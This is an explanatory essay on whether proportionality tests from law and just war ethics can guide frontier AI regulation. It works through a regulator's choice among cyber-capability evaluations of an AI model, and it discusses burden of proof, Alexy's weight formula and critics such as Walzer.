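# Can proportionality in frontier technology governance be made precise without becoming an excuse for permissiveness?

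## What does a proportionality test ask?

Proportionality is the principle that a restriction should be no heavier than its purpose warrants. Prussian administrative courts turned it into a legal test in the late nineteenth century, mostly to limit police power. Courts in Canada, South Africa, Israel, the United Kingdom and the European Union have since adopted it, according to *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), an experimental study of how lawyers apply the principle.

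Technology regulators use "proportionality" more loosely, to mean that rules should match the risk a technology poses. Hardly anyone objects to that, but somebody has to do the weighing, and critics such as Michael Walzer, a philosopher of war, think this kind of weighing ends up justifying too much. Whether anyone can make the principle precise enough to avoid that depends on what the test requires of the person applying it.

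Suppose a regulator is deciding whether it may require a demanding test of a new AI model that a company plans to release next month. Criminals might use the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, which is code that anyone may read and reuse. The test would give a fair idea of how much the model could help them, but it would use the company's money and computing time and perhaps delay the launch.

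Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, work through almost exactly this case under EU law, which binds regulators to proportionality. Several of the co-authors work at the European AI Office, so they are partly writing about their own powers. Other regulators will soon face the same decision. The Australian government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate to make frontier AI companies accept independent evaluation of their models, though Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the thresholds have yet to be set.

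### The four steps

Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, sets out the version of the test that most legal theorists accept. The measure must pursue a legitimate goal and contribute to it. Any less intrusive measure must be less effective at achieving that goal. The burden must not be out of proportion to what the measure achieves.

The legitimate aim is usually easy to establish. Möller explains that courts ask whether some acceptable interest could justify the measure, not what officials privately wanted. In the AI case, protecting people from hackers is plainly such an interest. A regulator who secretly hoped the AI test would slow down a foreign competitor would therefore not lose on that ground alone, so long as the test also protected people who use the software. But some interests don't count at all. In an example Möller takes from another legal theorist, Mattias Kumm, disapproval of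 homosexuality should not help to justify the British ban on gay soldiers, and the European Court of Human Rights did not consider it when it reviewed the ban.

The next step is suitability. Möller sets the bar very low here: any contribution to the goal will do, because the point is only to weed out measures that burden someone for nothing. Mougan and colleagues want more than that. They ask for a minimum level of effectiveness, meaning that the test must reveal enough about the risk, and they judge this by four properties:

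- It is realistic: it imitates the messy conditions that an actual attacker would face.
- It is sensitive: it picks up differences in ability, which a test that every model passes cannot do.
- It is specific to the risk in question.
- It is rigorous by the standards of measurement science.

A test score only lets us infer what criminals would manage to do. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes a related point about systems that guess at people's personal attributes: if a claimed benefit depends on an uncertain inference, any assessment of that benefit has to account for the uncertainty.

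Necessity is the step that looks most like mathematics. A test is necessary if no other test reveals at least as much about the risk with less burden. Formally, let E(t) be how much a test t reveals about the risk, and B(t) the burden it imposes. Then t is necessary if there is no other test u with E(u) ≥ E(t) and B(u) < B(t).

Mougan and colleagues apply the necessity step to three published methods for testing whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval gives the model the stretch of code that contains a planted flaw. It is cheap to run, and a model that fails even with this help is probably not much use to a hacker, but the regulator learns little from a success. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, but the tester has to set up several systems to run it. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be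 the most expensive. They conclude that all three methods pass, because each includes tests that give a level of information no rival provides at lower cost. So even in their own example, the necessity step rules out wasteful versions of each method but doesn't settle the regulator's main decision, which is how demanding the test should be.

There is a further difficulty with "equally well". Möller calls the traditional wording simplistic, because the gentler alternative often has some drawback:

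- It may work less well. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House has settled on a voluntary framework for this kind of testing. That is lighter than a legal requirement, but a company with something to hide can decline.
- It may cost the public money, as it would if a government laboratory ran the test at its own expense.
- It may move the burden to someone else. The regulator could skip the test and rely on the people who maintain open-source software, many of them volunteers, to fix flaws faster.

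Canadian courts tend to deal with such trade-offs at the necessity step, while German courts leave them for the balancing step. Möller prefers the German order because it is clearer, but thinks the important thing is that courts compare all the options with one another at some step.

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* treats two steps of the test, suitability and necessity, as empirical, and the other two, the aim and the balancing, as matters of value judgment. In AI testing, the empirical steps can also require value judgments. One test may reveal more about one aspect of a risk and less about another, and Mougan and colleagues accept that someone then has to make a normative judgment about whether the difference matters.

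The last step is balancing, in which the regulator chooses among the remaining tests. Mougan and colleagues hold that the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. They want the regulator to consider how likely and how severe the harm is, how confident anyone can be in those estimates, and how large the company is. A small firm can cite its size, though the regulator should also consider how far the firm caused its own difficulties. They suggest starting with a cheap test. The regulator requires HonestCyberEval, and if the model fails clearly, that may be enough. If the model does well, or the result is ambiguous, the company has to run BountyBench or CyberGym. This seems sensible, and under it the answer to the regulator's question is "not yet, but possibly". But the procedure doesn't specify how much burden a given amount of information justifies. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that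 the final choice is a "scientifically grounded normative judgment".

"Balancing" is also ambiguous, and Möller separates two meanings. One is a cost-benefit comparison of the competing interests, and the other is moral argument about which interest should take priority. The two can give different answers. Killing one randomly chosen person for organs that would save five has greater benefits than costs, yet everyone agrees that it would be disproportionate. A regulator who only adds up costs and benefits could similarly miss that the people a hacker would harm never agreed to bear the risk and get none of the company's profit.

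Courts apply these steps less neatly than the sequence suggests. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019) summarises a study of top courts in Canada, Germany, India, Israel, Poland and South Africa. In most of them, judges who struck a measure down usually found that it failed both necessity and balancing. One explanation the Institute offers is that judges like the flexibility of balancing but worry that it looks political, so they support it by finding that the measure failed other steps too.

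### Who has to justify what

So far the company has been the party with something to lose, and the regulator has had to defend the test. This is the constitutional use of proportionality, which protects whoever holds a right against the state. The UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) shows how demanding it can be. In 2009 the Treasury ordered every firm in the British financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. Although the aim was very weighty, the court set the order aside, by five votes to four on this point. The majority saw no good reason to single out Bank Mellat, because the risk came with banking in general and comparable banks posed it too. Lord Sumption, who gave the lead judgment, described the exercise as "an exacting analysis of the factual evidence"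 (quoted in the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality*, 2013).

In the law of war, proportionality protects civilians, and the party about to cause harm must justify it. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan similarly starts from a presumption against harming people, so whoever wants to do it needs a justification. In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, he also insists on separating judgments of necessity, which compare an act with other ways of reaching the same goal, from judgments of proportionality, which compare the act's good effects with its bad ones.

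His example is a soldier on the unjust side who is about to kill 1,000 people. Two weapons would stop him equally well, but one would leave him in pain for life. Using the crueller weapon is wrong because the extra suffering is unnecessary, but it isn't disproportionate, since one man's injury is small next to 1,000 lives. The same distinction applies to an AI release. Enormous benefits might make the release proportionate, but the company would still have done wrong if it had skipped a cheap safeguard that preserved those benefits. A company may also have taken every useful precaution and still have a model whose remaining risks exceed its benefits, which would make releasing it disproportionate.

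McMahan admits that even a simple comparison of good and bad effects depends on the alternative they are measured against, and he now doubts that any general formula picks out the right one. For an AI company, the alternatives would include not releasing the model, releasing it six months later, and letting a competitor release something similar. The choice among them could easily change whether the release counts as proportionate.

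In regulation, proportionality means matching rules to risk, and it borrows from both traditions. It protects the public by applying stricter rules to riskier activities, and companies by ruling out rules stricter than the risk justifies. Who must justify what depends on how legislators draft the law. Under the Australian proposal, companies would have to identify and manage serious risks themselves and let outsiders check their work. The AI company Anthropic has circulated a draft US bill that divides these responsibilities differently. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test their models and report on them, but the government could stop a release only by going to a federal judge.

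Who bears the burden of proof can decide whether a test is carried out. Suppose the demanding test costs $3 million, and honest estimates of the harm it would help prevent run from $1 million to $100 million (the figures are invented). If the regulator has to show that the benefit exceeds the cost, it can't, and the company releases the model without the test. If the company has to show that the cost exceeds the benefit, it can't do that either, and the test goes ahead. The evidence and the principle are the same in both cases, but proportionality restrains the regulator in the first and the company in the second. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm, which supports placing the burden on the company.

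### Some terms

A general-purpose technology has many uses across the economy, most of which nobody can foresee when it is released. Electricity is the usual example. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Australian government uses similar wording, "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". Under either definition, an unchanged model can stop counting as frontier AI because someone builds a better one.

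Permissiveness means allowing a harmful or risky activity that a sound application of the stated standard would have restricted, so allowing a risk is not permissive in itself. The regulator may well be right under the tiered procedure to let the model in the example through if it clearly fails HonestCyberEval. It would be permissive to let the model through after it does well, just to avoid a dispute.

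Complacency means continuing to accept a risk without checking whether the reasons for accepting it still hold. The regulator might be right to stop at the cheap test this year. But if it approves next year's models because this year's model failed that test, it has become complacent, even if nothing goes wrong. Calibrated risk acceptance means accepting a risk on stated grounds and within stated limits, then checking the estimates against what happens. Here the regulator would record why the cheap test was enough and what result would trigger a harder one, and would later compare its estimate with actual attacks.

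There is some experimental evidence that people slide from one into the other. In experiments summarised by the Israel Democracy Institute, people were more willing to approve a restriction on rights if it was temporary, and then more willing to renew it because it already existed. The experiments concerned restrictions, not permissions, so the parallel is only suggestive.

### What "operationalise" demands

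Operationalising proportionality means turning it into a procedure that people can follow and that affects what they decide. Two competent assessors who apply it to the same evidence should reach similar verdicts, and some of those verdicts should be refusals.

The legal record is not encouraging on whether proportionality can be made precise. In Bank Mellat's case, one High Court judge and all three Court of Appeal judges rejected the bank's substantive challenge. The Supreme Court then upheld it by five to four, so the bank won even though eight of the thirteen judges who considered the question had sided with the Treasury.

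Experiments suggest the same. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* asked 331 lawyers and legal academics to judge cases of targeted killing, meaning military strikes on individual terrorist suspects. Their verdicts varied with the relevant facts, as they should, but also with their ideological preferences. This was true whether they used the full set of steps or balancing alone, so writing out the steps did not solve the problem. The Israel Democracy Institute lists 289 academics from 11 countries and 234 military officers among the participants in *Unreliable Protection* (2020), a study of judgments about civilian casualties. Experts and officers responded well to the relevant factors. But the academics could not reach reasonable agreement on how many civilian deaths were acceptable, and *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, concludes that this casts serious doubt on their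 ability to give practical guidance.

These were hard moral dilemmas about killing, and choosing an AI test may be easier because a regulator can tie its decision to a score. The wording of a test can also change results. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that people protected rights more strongly when they focused on necessity than when they focused on balancing. Assessors who agree aren't necessarily right, since two who approve everything will always agree.

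That is the reason for the second demand. In Bank Mellat, the court refused a restriction, but a procedure could strike down burdensome rules every year and never stop a dangerous release. Counting refused models won't settle the matter either, because a sound test would refuse none in a year when every model was safe. A better check is whether anyone has said in advance what evidence would lead to a refusal, as the Anthropic draft does. It would let the government block a model only when there is a foreseeable near-term risk that over 50 people will die or suffer serious injury, or that damage will exceed $1 billion. The danger must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control. Baker Botts observes that no incident the leading laboratories have recently disclosed has done harm on that scale. But the condition concerns foreseeable risk,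 not past damage, and no judge has yet had to decide what evidence would meet it.

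## Why do critics say proportional reasoning excuses harm?

A standard can allow refusals in principle and still hardly ever lead to one. Michael Walzer thinks this is roughly the history of proportionality in war. In *On Proportionality*, published in The New Republic in January 2009 during Israel's war in Gaza, he called proportionality a dangerous idea and wrote that people had used it "far more often to justify than to criticize" excessive violence. Constitutional lawyers and Catholic theologians have made similar complaints about weighing competing considerations in their own fields.

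### Walzer's tank factory

Walzer's standard example is an Allied air raid on a German tank factory in a working-class neighbourhood during the Second World War. The Allies don't want to kill the people who live there, but they know that the bombs will kill some of them, and they judge the number "not disproportionate" to the damage the tanks would do. Walzer thinks this is a good argument and that it justifies some number of deaths, but he can't find the number at which it stops working. The factory could produce many tanks, and they could do a great deal of damage, so a planner can defend a higher death toll by counting damage further into the future. A planner who weighs the deaths against the aim of defeating the Nazis can justify almost any number.

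Walzer then applied the argument to Gaza from Israel's side. Hamas rockets had once reached only nearby towns but could now hit cities 30 or 40 kilometres away, and he expected another six months of the same ceasefire to bring Tel Aviv within range. He asked how many civilian deaths would be "not disproportionate" to preventing that, and answered that the number would be too high. Critics had called the war disproportionate on its first day, but he thought the idea of proportionality, honestly applied, would often go against them.

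Walzer (2020), in *Proportionality and Responsibility*, describes a minimalist version of the constraint, which prohibits almost no military act, and a maximalist version, which prohibits nearly all of them. The tank factory example belongs to the minimalist version. The maximalist version appears when a modern army fights insurgents who live among civilians. The target may be a single fighter in a village, or a team firing rockets from the front of an apartment building, so even a few civilian deaths seem hard to justify. If the insurgents' attacks mostly fail, the army also does most of the killing. Walzer puts the ratio of deaths at 100 to 1 in the Gaza war of 2008–09. He thinks it is a mistake to compare the two sides' death tolls, because proportionality in war is about what an attack will achieve, not about getting even.

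Both versions apply the same principle, but one compares harm with the benefit of the whole war and the other with the benefit of hitting a single target. Suppose, unrealistically, that harm and benefit can be measured in the same unit. A war aim has value V, and an army needs n equally useful strikes to achieve it, each causing harm h. Each strike contributes V/n, so it is proportionate only if h is at most V/n. But a planner who compares each strike with the whole war aim checks only that h is at most V. With 100 strikes, that test would let him approve total harm of up to 100 times the value of the war aim.

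The restrictive mistake is to assess each strike alone when strikes achieve little singly but a lot together, which makes all of them seem pointless. Walzer suggests measuring the value of stopping the attacks overall, which he thinks might give a useful standard. But that is very close to the question that led him to "too many" in 2009, and he doesn't explain what would limit it this time. The natural fix is to count harm over the same range as benefit, so that anyone who claims the value of the whole campaign has to weigh all of its deaths against that value.

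Walzer calls his own remedy responsibility. Soldiers have to try to prevent civilian deaths, not just avoid intending them, and accept some sacrifice and risk in doing so. He imagines an army with an acceptable plan of attack. A junior officer suggests a change that would make the soldiers safer and the civilians less safe, though still within the proportionality limit. Walzer thinks the army should refuse. Another officer has a plan that greatly reduces the danger to civilians and slightly increases the danger to soldiers, without endangering the mission. Walzer thinks the army should probably accept this one, but he is less sure. All of these plans pass the proportionality test, so the army can't use that test alone to choose among them.

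If a technology company drops a safeguard to launch sooner, it moves risk from itself to the public. The decision can still count as proportionate if the expected harm looks smaller than the benefit.

Walzer thinks nobody can say how much risk soldiers must accept, but that we can sometimes say they haven't accepted enough. An army that warns civilians to leave an area and then attacks it indiscriminately has not done enough, because many people stay. They may be old or ill, be caring for someone who is, or have nowhere to go.

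### Does passing the test justify anything?

Walzer objects to what proportionality justifies, but McMahan would say that it doesn't justify anything. In his account, proportionality limits justifications that come from elsewhere. A harm may be justified because the victim deserves it, has consented to it, or is responsible for a threat that someone has to stop, or because it is the lesser evil. None of the first three applies to the families near the tank factory, so the Allies need a lesser-evil justification. On the common view that McMahan describes, the harm they prevent must then be *substantially* greater than the harm they inflict. The raid might still pass, but the planner must show more than that the deaths were "not disproportionate".

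McMahan's necessity constraint covers much of the rest. An attack satisfies it only if it is the morally best way to achieve the aim, given the chance of success, the burden on the attacker and the harm to bystanders. The officer who would spare many civilians at slight risk to the soldiers seems to have the better plan by that standard. Walzer's first question in The New Republic, whether there are other ways of reaching the goal, is also about necessity. So a good part of his objection is to using balancing on its own.

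Courts usually apply the necessity step of the proportionality test to protect whoever faces a restriction. A regulator who copies their version gets a rule against burdening companies needlessly, but that rule doesn't stop companies from exposing the public to needless risks.

McMahan also thinks the law would be worse off without proportionality. He wants it to be able to condemn a war that is necessary for a just cause but likely to escalate to nuclear weapons. He cites a 2005 case in which the International Court of Justice used the principle critically, observing that Uganda's seizure of airports and towns hundreds of kilometres inside the Congo did not seem proportionate to the cross-border attacks Uganda said it was answering. This is only one case, and Walzer's claim is about what happened "far more often". But Walzer gives no count, so his historical claim is best treated as an informed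 impression.

Drew Christiansen, a Jesuit priest, answered Walzer more bluntly in the Catholic magazine America. He thought that disproportion is sometimes obvious without philosophical analysis. In 1989 the United States invaded Panama to arrest Manuel Noriega, the general who ruled the country. At least 300 people died, perhaps as many as 3,000, and the fighting razed a neighbourhood. Christiansen wrote that experienced officers needed no precise calculation to know that this was too much force. He argued that ethical reasoning is more likely to go wrong as it moves away from such intuitions, and that it then produces rationalisations. Christiansen partly shared Walzer's worry about clever weighing, but complained that Walzer had done it himself on Israel's behalf.

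He also quotes an Israeli general, Gadi Eisenkot, who told a newspaper that the army would use "disproportionate power" against villages from which anyone fired on Israel. Eisenkot was setting proportionality aside, so the quote is not an example of someone using it to excuse harm.

Common sense works reasonably well for extreme cases, but Christiansen expects too much of it. He relies heavily on the ratio of civilian to military deaths. As a reader pointed out beneath the article, proportionality usually compares foreseeable harm with intended good, which no ratio of deaths can measure. Another reader doubted that Walzer had called Israel's tactics proportionate at all. People have also had a long time to form intuitions about bombing villages, but very few have any intuition about how much a new AI model helps a hacker.

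### Rights on the scales

In the same year, Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional lawyer, published *Proportionality: An assault on human rights?* Madhav Khosla wrote a reply and described the dispute in Law and Other Things' *Proportionality as a Standard of Rights Review*. According to Khosla, Tsakyrakis thinks the test gives judges an illusion of objectivity and forces them to weigh individual rights against public interests, which in effect makes the rights tradable.

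An example that Möller uses for another purpose shows why this bothers people. A city bans a demonstration because it might attract violent counter-demonstrators. Preventing injuries is a legitimate aim, and the ban serves it. The city could instead send enough police to protect everyone, at public expense. If a judge just adds up the harms and expenses, the case for silencing the demonstrators gets stronger as their opponents threaten more violence, and anyone who takes free speech seriously will think that result is wrong.

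The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin avoided the problem by treating rights as trumps, which normally defeat competing interests without being weighed against them. Möller believes even Dworkin's theory has to make room for balancing, although he doesn't press the point. Möller's view has some support, since rights that only normally prevail have exceptions, and someone has to decide when those apply.

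Khosla replies that Tsakyrakis is right to object to certain kinds of balancing but wrong to think that proportionality requires them. A judge in the demonstration case may hold that threats from opponents are no reason to restrict a speaker, and then leave the threats out of the balance. The German legal scholars Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister, who joined the debate in 2012, similarly argue that balancing structures an argument, and that the assessor still has to defend the weights with moral reasons.

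Khosla does credit Tsakyrakis with a useful warning about courts that treat the separate steps as a farce. The earlier steps are supposed to remove bad cases before balancing begins. If a judge lets every case through those steps, the outcome depends entirely on balancing, where she has the most freedom.

### Acts that no benefit can justify

The Catholic dispute was about whether some acts should never be weighed at all. The Church had long taught that a few acts are intrinsically evil, meaning wrong whatever the circumstances. From the mid-1960s, theologians who became known as proportionalists held that we can judge an act only by considering all its good and bad consequences in context. Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, agreed that people routinely judge acts this way but denied that it works in every case.

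Pope John Paul II rejected proportionalism in *Veritatis Splendor* (1993), an encyclical, or formal letter on Church teaching. The foreword to *Splendor of Truth*, a book about the encyclical, calls the entire letter a sustained argument against the theory. The legal philosopher John Finnis, in *Veritatis Splendor* (2015), takes the encyclical's central teaching to be that some moral norms have no exceptions.

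John Paul II criticizes a theory that splits morality into two levels. In this theory, "good" and "evil" describe a person's basic choice for or against God, while particular acts are only "right" or "wrong", depending on "a technical calculation of the proportion" of goods and evils that result. He objects that a person could then keep breaking God's commandments, deliberately and gravely, and still count as good.

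The Vatican's position still allows some weighing. John Paul II distinguishes positive duties from prohibitions. People carrying out a positive duty have to judge whether it applies in the situation, since other duties may be more urgent. Only the prohibitions on intrinsically evil acts allow no exceptions.

Most technological risk falls outside those prohibitions. A company that releases an AI model doesn't intend the attack that a hacker later carries out with it. Catholic ethics judges such unintended harms by the doctrine of double effect, which requires a proportionate reason for accepting them. (Walzer's argument about soldiers' risks began as a proposed revision of that doctrine.) So the encyclical is a poor basis for rejecting risk-benefit comparison in general. It does support exempting a few prohibitions from the comparison, which has a practical advantage because nobody can then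 get around them by promising larger benefits.

But people can evade absolute rules too, because whether a rule applies depends on how someone describes the act. A pilot who would never agree to bomb civilians might agree to bomb a factory with civilians next door.

### Five separate claims

These critics are worried about different things, and their complaints come apart into five claims. Each one predicts something that an observer could look for:

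- **The aim is elastic.** An assessor could reverse the verdict by redescribing the aim, with all the facts unchanged.
- **The goods have no common measure.** Assessors could agree on every fact and still have no scale on which to rank the options.
- **The vocabulary makes a choice look like a finding.** Written decisions would report weights without giving moral reasons for them.
- **The beneficiary does the weighing.** Independent assessors would refuse more often on the same evidence.
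- **People inflate the benefits.** Promised benefits would regularly turn out smaller than forecast, and harms would not.

Möller thinks critics keep confusing proportionality with one author's theory of it, or with one court's bad decision. Finding Robert Nozick's theory of justice unconvincing is no reason to give up on justice. Möller therefore argues that a critic who wants to reject proportionality must build the strongest version of it and show that even this fails.

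That is fair as philosophy, but a regulator also needs to know how the test works in practice. Ordinary officials will apply it under deadlines while companies lobby them. If they keep erring in the same direction, the test is a bad tool for them, even if its best version is sound.

The claim that the aim is elastic is the most serious of the five, because the four steps include no rule for how broadly an assessor should describe the aim.

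The British ban on gay soldiers is an example. The government could not cite disapproval of homosexuality as an aim, so it cited the need to avoid tension between gay and straight soldiers, which might damage morale and fighting power. Much of that tension would have come from disapproval of homosexuality, so the government had brought back the excluded aim under a more respectable name. As Möller notes, the ban also served the new aim very effectively, since it left no openly gay soldiers in the army. The European Court of Human Rights considered a gentler alternative, a code of conduct, so the test's later steps can catch some of what the first one misses. Still, this criticism counts against the test itself. The remedy is to define the aim before the weighing starts and to match it to the scale of the decision. A company that wants to release one AI model should be able to cite what that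 model would do for medicine, but not everything AI might ever do for medicine.

The lack of a common measure, which philosophers call incommensurability, is harder to fix. Suppose a regulator can't say whether earlier diagnoses for some patients outweigh the theft of other people's medical records. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement on one side, such as one more early diagnosis, should settle the matter. If she still can't say, they were not equal, and she was not measuring them on a single scale.

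Khosla deliberately leaves this philosophical question aside. Möller answers that balancing can mean moral argument about priorities, which doesn't need a scale. This preserves the principle, but the test loses much of the precision a regulator might have wanted from it, because two regulators can argue well and in good faith and still reach different verdicts.

 Incommensurability doesn't favour permission in particular, however. When nobody can rank the options, the result depends on who had to justify what.

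The complaint about vocabulary is mostly about misuse. Möller openly says that even deciding which aims are legitimate requires a moral argument, and Mougan and colleagues are similarly open about their final choice of an AI test. Numbers make it easier to hide the choice, as critics say of the "weight formula" that the legal theorist Robert Alexy devised for balancing. But an assessor can answer the complaint by writing down her reasons for each weight.

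Self-interest can distort how any standard is applied, even an absolute ban, if the party that gains decides whether the ban applies. It does more damage when the standard is flexible, because a biased assessor has more discretion. Courts reduce the problem by giving the decision to someone outside the dispute. That isn't an option on a battlefield, so Walzer leaves the judgment to officers and hopes that better training will make them competent, but training does little about their interest in protecting their own soldiers. Technology regulators usually have time to bring in an outsider, so they have less excuse for leaving the weighing to the company.

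Walzer's examples don't establish whether people inflate the benefits, which is an empirical question. He points out that we can only speculate about the future, but this applies to forecasts of harm as well. His cases do suggest why errors about benefits might go uncorrected for longer. The benefit of bombing the factory is preventing the damage the tanks would have done. Nobody can observe that damage to check the estimate, but people can count the dead civilians. Some benefits of a new technology are easier to check. If a company says its model will shorten drug trials, a regulator can check the length of trials two years later. If it says the model will prevent cyberattacks, she has to estimate how many there would have been without it.

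## Does weighing under uncertainty favour permission?

An assessor who can't check a forecast still has to decide how far to trust it, and that decision alone can settle a case. Robert Alexy's "weight formula" makes this clear by including a separate factor for the reliability of the evidence. *On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) responds to critics such as the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought judges weigh either arbitrarily or out of habit.

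### The weight formula

Under Alexy's Law of Balancing, the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. So a judge has to rate how much each side stands to lose. Alexy grades these losses as light, moderate or serious, with values of 1, 2 and 4.

Some cases are easy to grade. Germany's constitutional court treated compulsory health warnings on tobacco as a light interference with the producers' business, and the health risks of smoking as a serious reason for it. A case about the satirical magazine Titanic was harder. The magazine had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later edition, a "cripple", and a lower court had ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks in damages. The constitutional court regarded the damages as a serious interference with free expression (4). It considered "born Murderer" a moderate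 injury at most (2), because the magazine had given other people similar joke descriptions, so damages for those words were disproportionate. It considered "cripple" a serious injury (4), which made the two sides equal, and it let the damages for that word stand.

The complete formula multiplies three factors on each side:

score = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

Side 1 is the principle that the measure restricts, and side 2 is the principle it serves. The factors are:

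- I, the seriousness of the interference. On side 2, this means the harm that would follow without the measure.
- W, the abstract weight, or how important the principle is before anyone looks at the facts. Life has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. García-Yzaguirre, in *Abstract Weight Revisited*, describes it as a priority that the facts of a case can still override.
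- R, the reliability of the evidence. Reliable premises get 1, plausible ones 1/2, and premises that are merely "not evidently false" 1/4.

If the score is above 1, the measure is disproportionate. If the score is exactly 1, the measure stands, so in constitutional review a tie favours whatever the legislature has decided.

The reliability factor comes from a second rule, Alexy's Epistemic Law of Balancing. The more heavily an interference with a constitutional right weighs, the more certain its underlying premises must be.

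Alexy offers the numbers only as an illustration and doesn't claim that anyone can measure rights this precisely. Other scholars still criticise his approach. *Una vez más* accepts both laws of balancing but finds the mathematics highly open to criticism. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that his theory matches the German court's practice only in part, and fits badly in cases where the court strikes down a statute. The formula is still useful for showing what an assessor has assumed.

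### Who gets the discount?

In this simplified example with invented ratings, a company wants to release an AI model that might do serious harm (4) and would bring a moderate benefit (2). The evidence for both is weak (1/4). The abstract weights are equal, so they drop out. The example also assumes that only the party that must justify its position has its evidence discounted.

| Who must justify | Harm | Benefit | Verdict |
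|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator, for refusing | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 2 | Allow the release |
| The developer, for releasing | 4 | 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 | Refuse the release |

As with the $3 million test, the burden of proof decides the case.

Suppose a regulator weighs a harm of 4 against a benefit of 2 and, because both are uncertain, discounts each to a quarter of its value. The harm then counts for 1 and the benefit for 0.5, so she refuses the release. Equal discounts leave the more serious side ahead, so weighing under uncertainty doesn't favour permission in itself. It does favour the side with better evidence. If the benefit were certain, it would keep its full value of 2 and outweigh the discounted harm. This could easily happen with a new product, because customers may already be enjoying the benefit while the harm has yet to occur.

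Alexy's formula allows both sides to be discounted for uncertainty, but in his main example only one is. The German parliament had banned cannabis products, and the constitutional court called its factual assumptions merely "maintainable", which Alexy scores as 1/2. He gives the loss of liberty a reliability of 1, because a ban certainly restricts liberty. Even if the danger to public health was serious, which scores 4, it then counted for only 4 × 1/2 = 2. The court still upheld the ban, so Alexy infers that it must have rated the loss of liberty as moderate at most.

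The case shows that a state can restrict something on uncertain evidence and win. But Alexy worked backwards from the verdict to the weights. A judge who had already made up her mind could do the same, which worries critics of the formula.

A company could also misuse the reasoning about certainty by treating an uncertain benefit as if it were as certain as the company's lost sales. Refusing a release certainly stops the company from selling its model, but it might not deprive patients of a cure, because the model might never have produced one. Suppose the lost sales are a light burden (1 × 1 = 1) and the cure would be a serious benefit with weak evidence (4 × 1/4 = 1). Together they add up to 2, but multiplying the size of the cure by the certainty of the lost sales gives 4 × 1 = 4.

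A coarse scale also favours permission when the possible harm is extreme. On the three-grade scale, a cyberattack that closes one hospital and one that closes every hospital in the country may both count as "serious". Neither can score above 4, or above 1 when the evidence is weak. Alexy also offers a nine-grade scale from 1 to 256, on which life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub would score 256. If the regulator rates the worst cyberattack at 256 and the benefit in the middle of the scale at 16, and still multiplies the harm by 1/4 for weak evidence, the harm outweighs the benefit by 64 to 16. She can then refuse the release even though she carries the burden of proof.

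The finer scale has the opposite weakness. It grades reliability rather than probability, so a fear that is "not evidently false" gets 1/4 whether its chance of coming true is one in five or one in a billion. A far-fetched catastrophe could then outweigh almost any ordinary benefit. The regulator needs a way to decide which fears should enter the calculation.

In practice, the burden of proof often falls on the people at risk. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of EU policy, consumers and their associations must in most cases show that a product is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions, because legislators presume they are hazardous and require the manufacturer to do the scientific work needed to show otherwise. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows officials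 to reverse the burden for other products case by case, but not as a general rule. So a new technology with no approval scheme of its own will usually be allowed until someone shows it is dangerous, and the company will often hold the data its critics would need to do that.

### The duty not to protect too little

German constitutional law offers one correction by pairing its ban on excessive restriction with a ban on insufficient protection. The right to life and physical integrity obliges the state to protect people, including from private parties, so the state can also breach the constitution by permitting too much.

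The most extreme test of this duty came from a German woman living in Zürich. She feared that the new particle collider at CERN, the European nuclear research organisation near Geneva, would create small black holes that would grow and destroy the Earth, in the worst case within five years. She wanted the German government to press CERN to limit the collider's energy to levels that older machines had used.

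The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) accepted a principle that sounds very protective: the greater the potential danger to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state has to act. The possibility that a scientific project will cause an event of apocalyptic proportions must be practically excluded, according to the state of science and technology. If experts are seriously discussing such an outcome, or can't entirely rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions and must not take part in the dangerous activity itself.

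The court gave no numbers. A simple rule of this kind would set the threshold for action at a fixed number of expected deaths. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten people is enough to require action, a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten thousand would be enough too.

Allowing regulators to act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is graver can conflict with Alexy's Epistemic Law, which requires more certainty for heavier restrictions. Both rules apply to a ban on a widely used technology meant to prevent a catastrophe. The Epistemic Law requires better evidence because the ban is a heavy restriction, while the other rule accepts weaker evidence because the harm is grave. Neither rule specifies how to resolve this conflict.

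The complaint about the collider failed anyway. The court held that a person who invokes the duty to protect must first show coherently that a danger exists. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court's finding that the complainant was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". Most physicists thought that any small black holes would evaporate at once, and pointed out that cosmic rays had always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without harm. The few scientists who disagreed argued only that nobody had refuted their theoretical scenario, and the court thought that if this were enough, nobody could do experimental physics.

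The first burden is on the critic, who has to describe a coherent route from the activity to the harm. Only then does the state have to deal with it. This seems a fair way to remove far-fetched fears. The worry that criminals will use an AI model to find software flaws would easily meet the critic's burden, since each step is familiar and a regulator can test some of them.

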